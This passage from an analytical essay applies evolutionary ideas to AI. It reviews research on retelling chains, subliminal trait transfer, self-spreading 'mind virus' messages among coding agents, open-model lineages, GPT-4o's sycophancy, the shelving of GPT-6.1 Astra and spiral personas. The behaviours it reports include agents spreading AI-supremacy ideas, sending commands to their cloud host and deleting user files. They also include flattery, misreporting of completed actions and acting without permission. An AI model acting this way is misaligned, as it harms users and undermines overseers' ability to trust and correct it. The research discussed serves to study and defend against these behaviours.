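Repeat business can reverse the result. Suppose an honest pitch persuades 50 percent of customers and a misleading one persuades 56 percent. After each purchase, 10 percent of customers leave for unrelated reasons, so a satisfied customer buys ten times on average. If customers who discover a lie never return, the misleading pitch is worse for the seller once the chance of discovery exceeds about 1.3 percent per purchase. If people buy the product only once, the seller loses nothing from later discovery unless the customer complains, returns the product or goes to court.

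Real sellers also face rivals who adapt. A company whose model wins 56 percent of contests against an untrained model loses that advantage when competitors train theirs the same way, but any added deception remains. El and Zou warn of such a race to the bottom, though their experiment covers only its first step. Rivals might instead expose each other's false claims, and platforms or regulators might intervene. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media.

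Simulated buyers will become more realistic if people leave their shopping to AI assistants, because the real buyer will then be a language model too. An assistant could be easier to fool than a person if sellers can practise on a copy of it millions of times. But it could also check every sales pitch against the product's specifications, which few people do. Either way, voters and social media readers have less protection than buyers, because they rarely find out that a particular message was false and have no equivalent of returning a product.

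## How language models copy text, traits and ideas

A winning sales pitch affects later pitches only if they resemble it. Tierra's programs copied their code with few errors, but a language model that passes on a message usually rewrites it and may change its wording, tone or point.

### Copying and reconstruction

Meme theory depends on fairly accurate copying, but the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy ideas. Instead, they build a new message from what they understood of the original, what they remember and what they expect. Someone who hears a familiar tune sung slightly flat will usually sing it back in tune, so the tune persists even though nobody copied the version they heard. Sperber used the term "attractors" for the forms that retellings tend towards, and his account is now known as cultural attraction theory.

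The two accounts predict different results when a message is retold many times. If people copy with small random errors, chains that begin with the same message slowly drift apart, whereas if retelling pulls messages towards an attractor, chains that begin with different messages grow alike. Suppose each retelling moves a message 20 percent of the way to the attractor. Two messages then keep 80 percent of their difference after one retelling but only 11 percent after ten (0.8¹⁰), so heredity is strong from one message to the next but nearly gone after ten retellings.

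Selection can operate alongside attraction. In 2002 Joseph Henrich and the anthropologist Robert Boyd showed that if there are several strong attractors, each retelling returns a message to the nearest one, which corrects small errors. The attractors then behave much like separate replicators, and people can prefer one to another.

### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran such chains with the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. It had no access to the earlier steps. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text.

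The clearest evidence of attraction comes from ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners that made the same claims with different degrees of certainty. Their certainty initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, the versions had converged, all averaging about 4.4. The gap between the five most cautious versions and the five boldest fell from 3.06 points to 0.25.

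Some facts lasted longer than others. The experimenters tracked 26 details in a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges and quotations were gone within one to three steps, so a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could disappear while the budget figure remained.

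One text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three was still recognisable at the end of a chain, and many chains had turned the disagreement into a list of factors to consider. The experimenters identified views by keywords, so they would have missed some that survived in other words.

Arguments also competed for space when they shared a text. In texts with four arguments about a housing policy or a controversial speaker, the arguments that the experimenters had classed as persuasive kept 25 percent of their key ideas and the weaker ones kept 14 percent. When each argument was in a text by itself, the persuasive ones had a small advantage for housing and none for the speaker. Whether an argument supported or opposed the proposal made little difference. These results resemble selection within a text, but competition seemed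 to hurt the weaker arguments more, and with only eight arguments that difference could be due to chance.

Emotions had several attractors. Among posts about changing jobs, anxious posts stayed anxious in 96 percent of chains, angry posts stayed angry in 94 percent, and joyful posts stayed joyful in 89 percent. Only 4 percent of disgusted posts stayed disgusted, and most of the rest became hopeful or anxious. Hopeful posts usually became joyful. The attractors also depended on the task. When the model was told in a final step to write for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that were still anxious fell from 96 to 27 percent.

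The standard instruction probably explains part of these results, because a model asked for the important parts can leave out the rest. It may even contribute to the convergence on moderate certainty, since summaries tend to drop both "might" and "undeniably". Running the same chains with an instruction to pass on everything would show how much of the effect comes from the model itself. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used only one model, and other models may have different attractors.

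They then showed human readers either the original texts or the final versions. People who read the original news article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for the final version. But readers rated the retold sweetener passages as more credible than the originals and were more willing to share them. A version can therefore lose information and still become more likely to spread, without anyone choosing it for that purpose.

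### Text that a model keeps returning to

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues looked for text that makes a model produce the same text again. In 2024 they kept feeding three small models their own output until the replies started repeating. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, typically took 13 steps, and the next, with 1.1 billion, took 21. The largest, with 7 billion, took 191 on average.

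The smaller models settled into polite offers of help. The largest ended one conversation by repeatedly praising ethical collaboration in almost the same words, alternating between "essential" and "vital". It kept the meaning but rarely the exact text. When the two smaller models took turns, they also settled on nearly identical text, but one always added a space at the beginning and the other a new line at the end, so the text kept changing slightly.

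One model in a group can determine what the others eventually write. In a group of three, two models could reply in several languages, but the third answered everything in English. After enough exchanges, all the text was in English.

Stenzel and colleagues describe these texts as self-replicating and compare them to memes that include a request to be repeated. But the polite replies they print contain no such request. A simpler explanation is that the models return to these replies from many starting points. If a settled reply is a replicator and someone changes a word in it, the next reply should keep the change. If the model restores the old wording instead, the text is an attractor, and its details have little effect on whether it recurs. The replies switch between "essential" and "vital", which suggests a mixture of replication and attraction.

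These models were small even for 2024, and larger ones took longer to settle. The times therefore say little about current models.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", although cats never appear in its fine-tuning data.

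Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from models trained separately. They also offered a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the other's had moved.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, can illustrate this. Its output on number tasks is *u* + *v*, its fondness for cats is *v*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises *v* to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. When the student learns to produce 1 on number tasks, gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5, so it gains half of the teacher's fondness for cats. In a differently built model, where fondness for cats is *u* − *v*, the same training leaves that fondness at 0.

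Later work has loosened the requirement that teacher and student share a starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what small open models had in common and trained thousands of students with different settings. They measured the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did. The table gives that share and, for those students only, the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal.

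| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same order of training data, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

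Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. Tang and colleagues tried many settings to find out whether transfer was possible, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in ordinary training. They also found that some models were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse.

Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the teacher's preference for an animal in one family of models, and 5 to 36 percent in another. That preference apparently changes how often the teacher produces each number.

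Researchers disagree about the rest of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapters, which many developers train in place of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity that produces the trait. Such a shift could not make a model prefer certain animals, including raccoons and frogs, and students did not pick up preferences for those animals either. Parts of the shift are specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

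This form of heredity is unreliable and inexact. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight more kinds of task, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales almost always passed from teacher to student, while a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that detected and blocked transfer without reducing performance on the task. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students picked up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own.

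The teacher can pass on a preference without writing the student's training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a hidden preference only scored the student's answers, and the student acquired the preference in some of the 48 experiments. The transfer stopped when the experimenters removed the difference in scores between judges with different preferences. A company that uses one model to grade another may therefore pass on the grader's preferences unintentionally.

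Subliminal learning lets models inherit traits, but it doesn't make those traits better at spreading. A fondness for cats, for example, doesn't lead developers to choose a teacher more often, so it isn't selected for. Such a trait could still become common if it is inherited alongside a useful one, as a harmless gene does when it sits next to a useful gene. If developers train many new models on the output of one that writes excellent code, the new models may also inherit its other traits. Developers wouldn't find these traits by inspecting the training text. The transfer is strongest between successive versions of the same model, which is also where a company is most likely to train one model on another's output.

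### Ideas that spread among coding agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a more open form of transmission, in which one agent persuades another to adopt an idea and pass it on. They call an idea a mind virus if agents that adopt it change their behaviour in ways that spread it. One of their examples is a deep love of whales. The developer of an agent that adopts the idea may or may not care about it.

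In the first setting, six agents had a coding project. They shared files, could send each other private messages and kept their own notes. One agent carried the idea from the start and could only send messages. The experimenters had developed the ideas beforehand by having a language model write variants and keeping those that spread best.

In one group layout, the first carrier could write to all five other agents. In the other, it could write to only one, so the idea could reach the remaining four only if that agent passed it on.

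At the end, the experimenters told the agents that their working memory was about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write notes. A separate model scored the notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose this measure because judging whole conversations or questioning agents afterwards gave erratic results. The measure misses agents that acted on an idea without recording it, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not write down its support for AI welfare.

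Harmless ideas about whales or the welfare of AI systems spread in nearly every model the experimenters tried. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Fewer agents adopted each idea in the layout with a single point of contact, because that contact often failed to pass it on. The experimenters had developed the ideas in the other layout, where the first carrier could do most of the spreading itself.

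Even a harmless idea could divert agents from the work someone was paying for. In one trial, agents assigned to write ordinary code planned software for translating whale calls instead. When the idea was AI supremacy, agents using Gemini 3 Flash often wrote files to preserve it and discussed getting rid of agents that hadn't adopted it. More dangerous acts were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud system it was running on.

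### Spread from one agent to the next

A group of six is too small to show whether an idea can persist without its original source, so the experimenters used chains of pairs. In each round, called a hop, a carrier met an agent that had never encountered the idea, and each had ten turns to act or send messages. The experimenters then erased the conversation, leaving only the agents' files. Newly infected agents became the carriers in the next hop. Some chains ran for ten hops.

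If a carrier passes an idea to a new agent with probability *p*, the idea multiplies only if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents on average. The same threshold applies to a disease. If *p* is 0.5, three meetings per carrier produce 1.5 new carriers on average, so one initial carrier leads to about 58 new carriers in the tenth round. With one meeting per carrier, the average falls to 0.5 and the idea dies out.

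Where an agent stored the idea made a large difference. Each agent could edit a file describing its character and goals, which loaded automatically whenever the agent started. It could also save other files, but had to choose to open them. The table covers messages that told agents to carry out a particular action and pass the instruction on.

| Carrier | Passed it on | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the new agent |
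|---|---|---|---|
| First agent in the chain | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, stored in the file that loads automatically | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, stored in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88 percent of later carriers used the file that loads automatically, so the average probability of passing the message on was about 50 percent. At that rate, the number of carriers would grow if each had slightly more than two meetings. If every carrier had used other files, each would have needed about six. Developers could therefore slow this spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their starting instructions.

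The rule assumes that every agent a carrier meets could adopt the idea and hasn't already. If 80 percent of agents are immune and a carrier succeeds with half of the rest, it needs more than ten meetings for the idea to spread, instead of more than two. Immunity can stop an idea without being universal, but it has to be more widespread where agents meet more often.

### Why the messages changed but kept spreading

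In chains carrying an ideology, the experimenters measured infection separately from belief. They had a model judge whether an agent's files were likely to make it pass something on, and they asked the agent questions designed to reveal whether it still held the original belief. With some messages, the share of infected agents stayed about the same from hop to hop while the belief faded.

For example, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into a custom of treating the next agent kindly and asking it to do the same. A message about American dominance became one about dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. A message about AI supremacy merged with the default instructions to be helpful and resourceful.

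Selection explains why the messages kept spreading. A message that lost its request to be passed on usually stopped there, so every message that reached the tenth hop had kept some version of the request. But a message could lose its political content and still be passed on. Each agent retold that content in its own words, and it moved towards something more acceptable to the models, much as the sweetener passages moved towards moderate certainty.

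Copying word for word prevents this. An agent that copies a text into a file doesn't reconstruct it, so the models' preferences have little chance to alter it. A detail with a 90 percent chance of surviving each retelling has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. If the chance per retelling is 99 percent, the chance of surviving ten is 90 percent. When the experimenters selected messages for keeping their ideology as well as spreading, the successful ones included instructions to copy at least some of their text exactly. So did most messages with instructions for agents to perform an action, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small initial drop.

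Exact copying also allowed the messages to evolve. In a separate test, the experimenters ran four of these action messages for 20 hops and erased every file except the one that loads automatically. Agents occasionally changed a message before saving it. The changed versions mostly died out for two messages and accumulated for the other two. Some of the final versions of these last two infected new agents more often than the original did.

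This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, with agents rather than experimenters making the changes. But the experimenters arranged every meeting and tested each late version only 50 times. At an infection rate of about 50 percent, chance alone would move the result by about seven points in either direction. The best of several versions is also likely to have scored somewhat above its true rate by chance.

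Attraction can easily be mistaken for selection in such experiments. Many of the successful messages used the same odd vocabulary of resonance, nodes and persistent consciousness, which also appears in some chatbot personas. But the vocabulary was about as common when Papadopoulos and colleagues asked the same language model to write new messages without any selection. References to sci-fi "nodes", for instance, appeared in 86 percent of the unselected messages and 79 percent of the selected ones. The model tended to write this way whenever it wrote about spreading ideas. The vocabulary may still have helped somewhat, since removing it made harmful messages spread less well on average, though some messages spread well without it.

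### What made agents resist

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones because many models refused them. To that extent, a message's success was aligned with users' interests. This alignment came from how developers had trained the models, and it was weaker in some models than in others. Harmful ideologies never spread in chains of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, but the experimenters found a message that persuaded the same model to delete a user's files by presenting this as routine tidying, so that the model didn't recognise the harm.

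Newer and more capable models tended to resist the messages better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them even when the experimenters put them in its own instructions, and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, however, was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The comparison slightly favours the resistant models, since the experimenters had developed the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. But they also tried to develop messages for Sonnet 4.6 and failed.

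Agents with no defined character or task were the most likely to adopt a message. Having a task limited the spread mainly because agents carrying the message returned to their work and did not pass it on. Agents also responded more suspiciously when their instructions described the contact as taking place on a social network.

The most effective protection was a paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas and telling it not to comply with requests to pass them on. In the main tests, this stopped the action messages completely. Some warned agents persuaded carriers to remove the message from their files. The experimenters then spent 15 rounds developing more than 150 new messages against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread further than one hop, and the best one made that hop only about 5 percent of the time.

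The warning works well because these messages depended on an explicit request to be passed on. Hiding the request made a message harder to recognise but gave its carriers less reason to spread it. Influence that needs no request could avoid this trade-off. In *Thought Virus*, one agent in a group of six received text that biased it towards a concept unrelated to the text. The bias spread to the whole group through ordinary messages, but it weakened along the way. An influence that weakens at every step will eventually be too faint to matter unless something strengthens it.

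### Spread outside the experiments

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A message now had to persuade an agent that was reading many other posts, and that agent had to write a post that persuaded the next one. Some messages infected the first reader, but none the experimenters found spread further by persuasion alone. The first reader's own post mixed the message with other topics from the site, and this diluted version failed to persuade the next agent. The experimenters had some success only when the message got agents to run a program that directly rewrote their instructions, as an ordinary computer virus might.

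A search of the real Moltbook covered about 1.4 million posts published up to March 2026. Removing one large spam campaign and filtering the rest left roughly 2,000 posts, from about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts at spreading an idea in this way. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule produced most of the activity. A few other agents followed the request to repost, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did. One invented religion kept going slightly longer, possibly because people had taken an interest in it.

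The search began with keywords such as requests to repost, so it could have missed subtler messages. It is still the study's only evidence about how often such ideas spread without the experimenters' help. In the experiments, people chose the ideas, placed them in the first agent and selected variants that spread. Most agents in the chains had little else to do, met a carrier automatically and could edit their own instructions. The infection rates therefore show that an idea can spread among agents under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often one would arise and spread unaided.

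## How released models are copied, kept and withdrawn

People copy released models every day, outside any experiment. When developers publish a model's weights, much of the copying leaves a public record. If a company keeps the weights private, only it can copy them, and outsiders have to rely on its announcements and on news reports.

### Family trees of open models

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can record which model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The trees link each parent to the models made from it by fine-tuning, merging, adding an adapter or quantizing (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware).

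One family tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children, and one has many more than the other. Across the site, quantized models and adapters rarely have descendants. The deepest trees span nearly 40 generations.

Being downloaded and being built on are different kinds of success, because a download does not by itself add a new variant to the population. The most downloaded model in the snapshot detects explicit images, while the one with the most models derived directly from it, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

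Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata, a structured description of its licence, languages, task and so on, as its DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata, gave more weight to those that few models share, and scored how closely two models matched from 0 to 1. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and the resemblance faded with distance in the family tree. Other formulas gave the same broad pattern, as did model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models.

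But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two children share only about 81, because they have mostly changed different ones. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same ways.

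### Why directed change is ambiguous

Laufer and colleagues call these shared changes drift, although biologists use that word for random change. About 15 percent of child models had a different licence from their parent. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent of the changes followed that order. If the changes had no consistent direction, even the best order would fit only about half of them. Most changes went from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.

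Derivative models listed a different task from their parents in 23 percent of cases, and 95 percent of those changes fitted a single order of tasks. They also supported fewer languages than their parents, with a strong trend towards English. Their model cards were about half as long, and about 30 percent of the models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market or from developers' habits, but the trends alone can't show which. Comparing parent models with their children measures only one of the Price equation's two terms, how children differ from their parents. It leaves out selection, the tendency of models with a certain trait to have more children. If every developer preferred permissive licences, the same trend would appear even if all models had the same number of children.

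Selection could still have caused the trend at a stage the records don't cover. A developer may try ten variants and upload only the best, or a habit such as choosing a permissive licence may spread among developers because models released that way attract more users. Someone who sees only the uploaded models can't distinguish either process from many developers having the same idea.

Another problem is that Laufer and colleagues judged the direction of licence changes by the number of changes each way. Suppose models with licence A have 900 children, models with licence B have 100, and one child in ten switches to the other licence, whichever its parent had. The records will show 90 changes from A to B and only ten from B to A, which looks like a preference for B even though nobody prefers it and people built more on models with licence A.

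Comparing rates of change for each licence would solve that problem. To test for selection, researchers could check whether, among children of the same parent, those with a new licence have more children of their own than those that kept the old one. Even then, a licence is a label that a developer types in, so its inheritance is little evidence of whether a behaviour such as flattery passes from parent to child.

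### Founders and merged models

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to track whether models work with images as well as text, a trait closer to what a model can do. Of 22,928 fine-tuned children of text-generating models, only 50 had a label for image-and-text tasks. Of 1,526 fine-tuned children of image-and-text models, 1,005 had that label. For a yes-or-no trait, the slope that measures heredity is the difference between these two rates, about 0.66. The true figure may be higher, since some children may have kept the ability but carried a different label.

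About 60 percent of image-and-text models have no recorded parent. Among those that descend from another such model, a few founders dominate. Donut, an early model that reads documents, was the parent in 28 percent of the fine-tuning links, and the top three parents together accounted for 49 percent. Biologists call this a founder effect, and it can make a lineage common even when that lineage is no better than others. Donut may have many of its descendants because it was available early.

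These counts show that some models have far more children than others, but not that the children of popular models are popular too, which Lewontin's third condition requires. Researchers could test this by correlating the number of children a model has with the number its children have, after allowing for the model's age and its publisher's fame.

Such a test would need better records. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers 2.56 million models up to February 2026, combines several metadata fields because any one may be incomplete. *Witness Overlap* (2026) cites methods that infer descent from the models themselves, for example by comparing their gradients or behavior. But even a complete family tree would miss some inheritance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, which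 excludes models that copy only the architecture or code.

Merging, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction, turns the trees into networks. They found it considerably rarer than the other ways of making a model and left it out of their measurements of resemblance. It is more common among text-generating models, where Cebrian counts 11,594 merging links, about half the number of fine-tuning links. If every merged model has at least two text-generating parents, those links represent at most about 5,800 merged models, or about one for every four fine-tuned models.

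Merging models can combine abilities that arose in separate lines. It can also spread a harmful trait beyond the line where it began, as sex does for selfish genes. A fine-tuned model that flatters users normally passes the habit only to its own descendants, but if someone merges it with a good coding model, the habit may spread among coding models too. Repeated merging also dilutes what each ancestor contributed. If every merge takes equal parts from two unrelated models, an ancestor's share of the weights falls to an eighth after three generations. A trait that depends on those weights may fade unless people keep choosing models that have it.

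Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models could end up in a single connected network. It would then be much harder to attribute a model's success to any one family.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A company fully controls which versions of its closed models it keeps and builds on, but users can influence its choices because it collects their ratings and wants their subscriptions. The best-documented example is OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, which it introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024.

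On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users' approval entered the process at two points, the first of which was training. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

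Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer has the higher total score as long as approval counts for less than 25 percent of the total. If approval starts at zero and two changes each add 15 percentage points to its share, the flattering answer comes out ahead only after both changes.

The second step was the choice between versions. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and trusted the users' response. Only this step was selection between variants, since in the first step gradient descent had changed the weights of a single model.

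OpenAI monitored the update for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could not have withdrawn an openly released model so completely, because anyone might have kept a copy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery of users who tire of it, but not of those who keep enjoying it. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user ratings looked good.

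### Attachment as a selection pressure

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. This was a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, although The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style in general as people-pleasing. According to OpenAI (2026), these subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

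OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after the share of users choosing it each day fell to 0.1 percent. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model, so that figure understates GPT-4o's appeal to those who could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers.

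User attachment acted as a selection pressure by keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI also says these users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a revised personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It doesn't describe either model as a descendant of GPT-4o. By its account, developers saw that people valued a trait in GPT-4o and built it into the later models, so the trait could outlast the weights that first produced it.

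It is less clear whether the pressure favoured warmth or flattery, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may sincerely call the agreement warmth. OpenAI could separate the two by offering users equally friendly models that differ in how often they correct users' mistakes. If subscribers abandoned the models that corrected them more often, their attachment would be selecting for flattery.

Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to copy the model themselves. Without the weights, they could only imitate its manner, though this might be enough to preserve a persona that had arisen on it.

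Business customers, by contrast, may want to keep an older model simply because replacing it is inconvenient. OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also offers organisations a limited transition period if their work relies on an older model. Hendrycks argued that systems companies depend on will be hard to switch off, and in this case dependence did keep older models available for longer.

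### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI selected against misbehaviour in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

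Hendrycks expected competition to favour agents that get more done with less supervision, and GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been such an agent. His critics Boudry and Friederich expected developers to reject models that showed signs of deceit, and OpenAI did so even though that meant giving up a more capable product. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since an agent that misreports its own actions could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

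OpenAI could reject a model only for problems its tests revealed. Suppose one candidate model in five is seriously deceptive, and the tests catch 80 percent of those. If OpenAI rejects every model the tests catch, about 5 percent of released models will be deceptive, rather than 20 percent. These will be the models whose deception the tests can't detect.

The long-term effect of rejecting a model also depends on which weights developers use to start the next one. If they start from the rejected model's weights, they have to remove the fault through further training, which may only hide it. If they go back to an earlier version, they can avoid faults that arose after that point, but they also lose the rejected model's other improvements.

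In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but objected that a private company had made it alone. Another company with the same test results, or OpenAI in a worse financial position, might have released the model.

### How few cases there are

OpenAI has stopped or delayed models and products for other reasons too. In 2023 it abandoned Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, according to Meyer's *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project* (2023). In March 2026 it indefinitely halted plans for a sexually explicit chatbot so it could study how intimate conversations with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The chatbot might well have attracted many users.

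In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time it had done so over safety. GPT-6 Astra came out the next month, so the concern only delayed its release.

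In these cases, users favoured models that pleased them, and business customers favoured models they had built their work around. OpenAI weighed both against cost, capability and the harm a model might do. Its priorities also changed. In April 2025 it overrode its testers' doubts because users liked the update, but in September 2026 it gave up a more capable model because of test results. It may have learned from the first episode, and it may also have been more cautious because an agent can do much more damage than a flattering chatbot.

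All of these cases come from one company, and much of the evidence is the company's own account. Zeff called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra rare for a major developer. Companies can discard candidates without telling anyone, so outsiders can't calculate how often a model fails because of deception, cost or poor ratings. They could if companies registered each candidate before testing and later recorded why they released or dropped it, much as medical researchers register clinical trials.

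## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

Some GPT-4o users grew attached to a character that the model played for them. In 2025 many of them posted their characters' writings online, including prompts that produced similar characters for other people. These posts offer a rare chance to see whether personas act as replicators outside the laboratory.

### The wave of 2025

Lopez (2025) described the phenomenon in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* after reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She found almost no cases before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. She called the characters "spiral personas" because many of them wrote about spirals, along with recursion, consciousness and awakening.

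In a typical case, a user reported in April that their chatbot had "awakened". By May the user was posting manifestos that the persona had written and calling the two of them a "dyad". In June the pair started a project, such as a new forum or a campaign for AI rights. By July the AI was writing nearly everything on the account, including long exchanges with other people's personas. The timing varied, and Lopez arranged the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

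Two kinds of text helped the personas spread or survive. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to produce a persona of this type in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. A "spore" stores information about one persona so that a user can restore it later or on a different model. Most spores were for private use, but some users distributed theirs widely.

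The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. Other large models could keep a persona going once a user had moved it there, often at the persona's suggestion, but Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas spontaneously. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise in cases. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering came in late April, too late to have caused it. Users also attributed the rise to a feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, but that feature arrived on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

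The effects on users ranged from benign to severe. Some relationships looked like unusual friendships, and psychosis was uncommon. Lopez believes that personas prevented some suicides and caused others. She judged most cases parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced its user's false beliefs, including an inflated sense of importance.

### Cases that public posts miss

A search of public accounts mostly finds personas whose users post about them. Suppose 5 percent of spiral personas urge their users to publicise them, and 60 percent of those users do, compared with 2 percent of other users. Personas that urge publicity would then make up about 60 percent of those on public view, despite being only 5 percent of the total.

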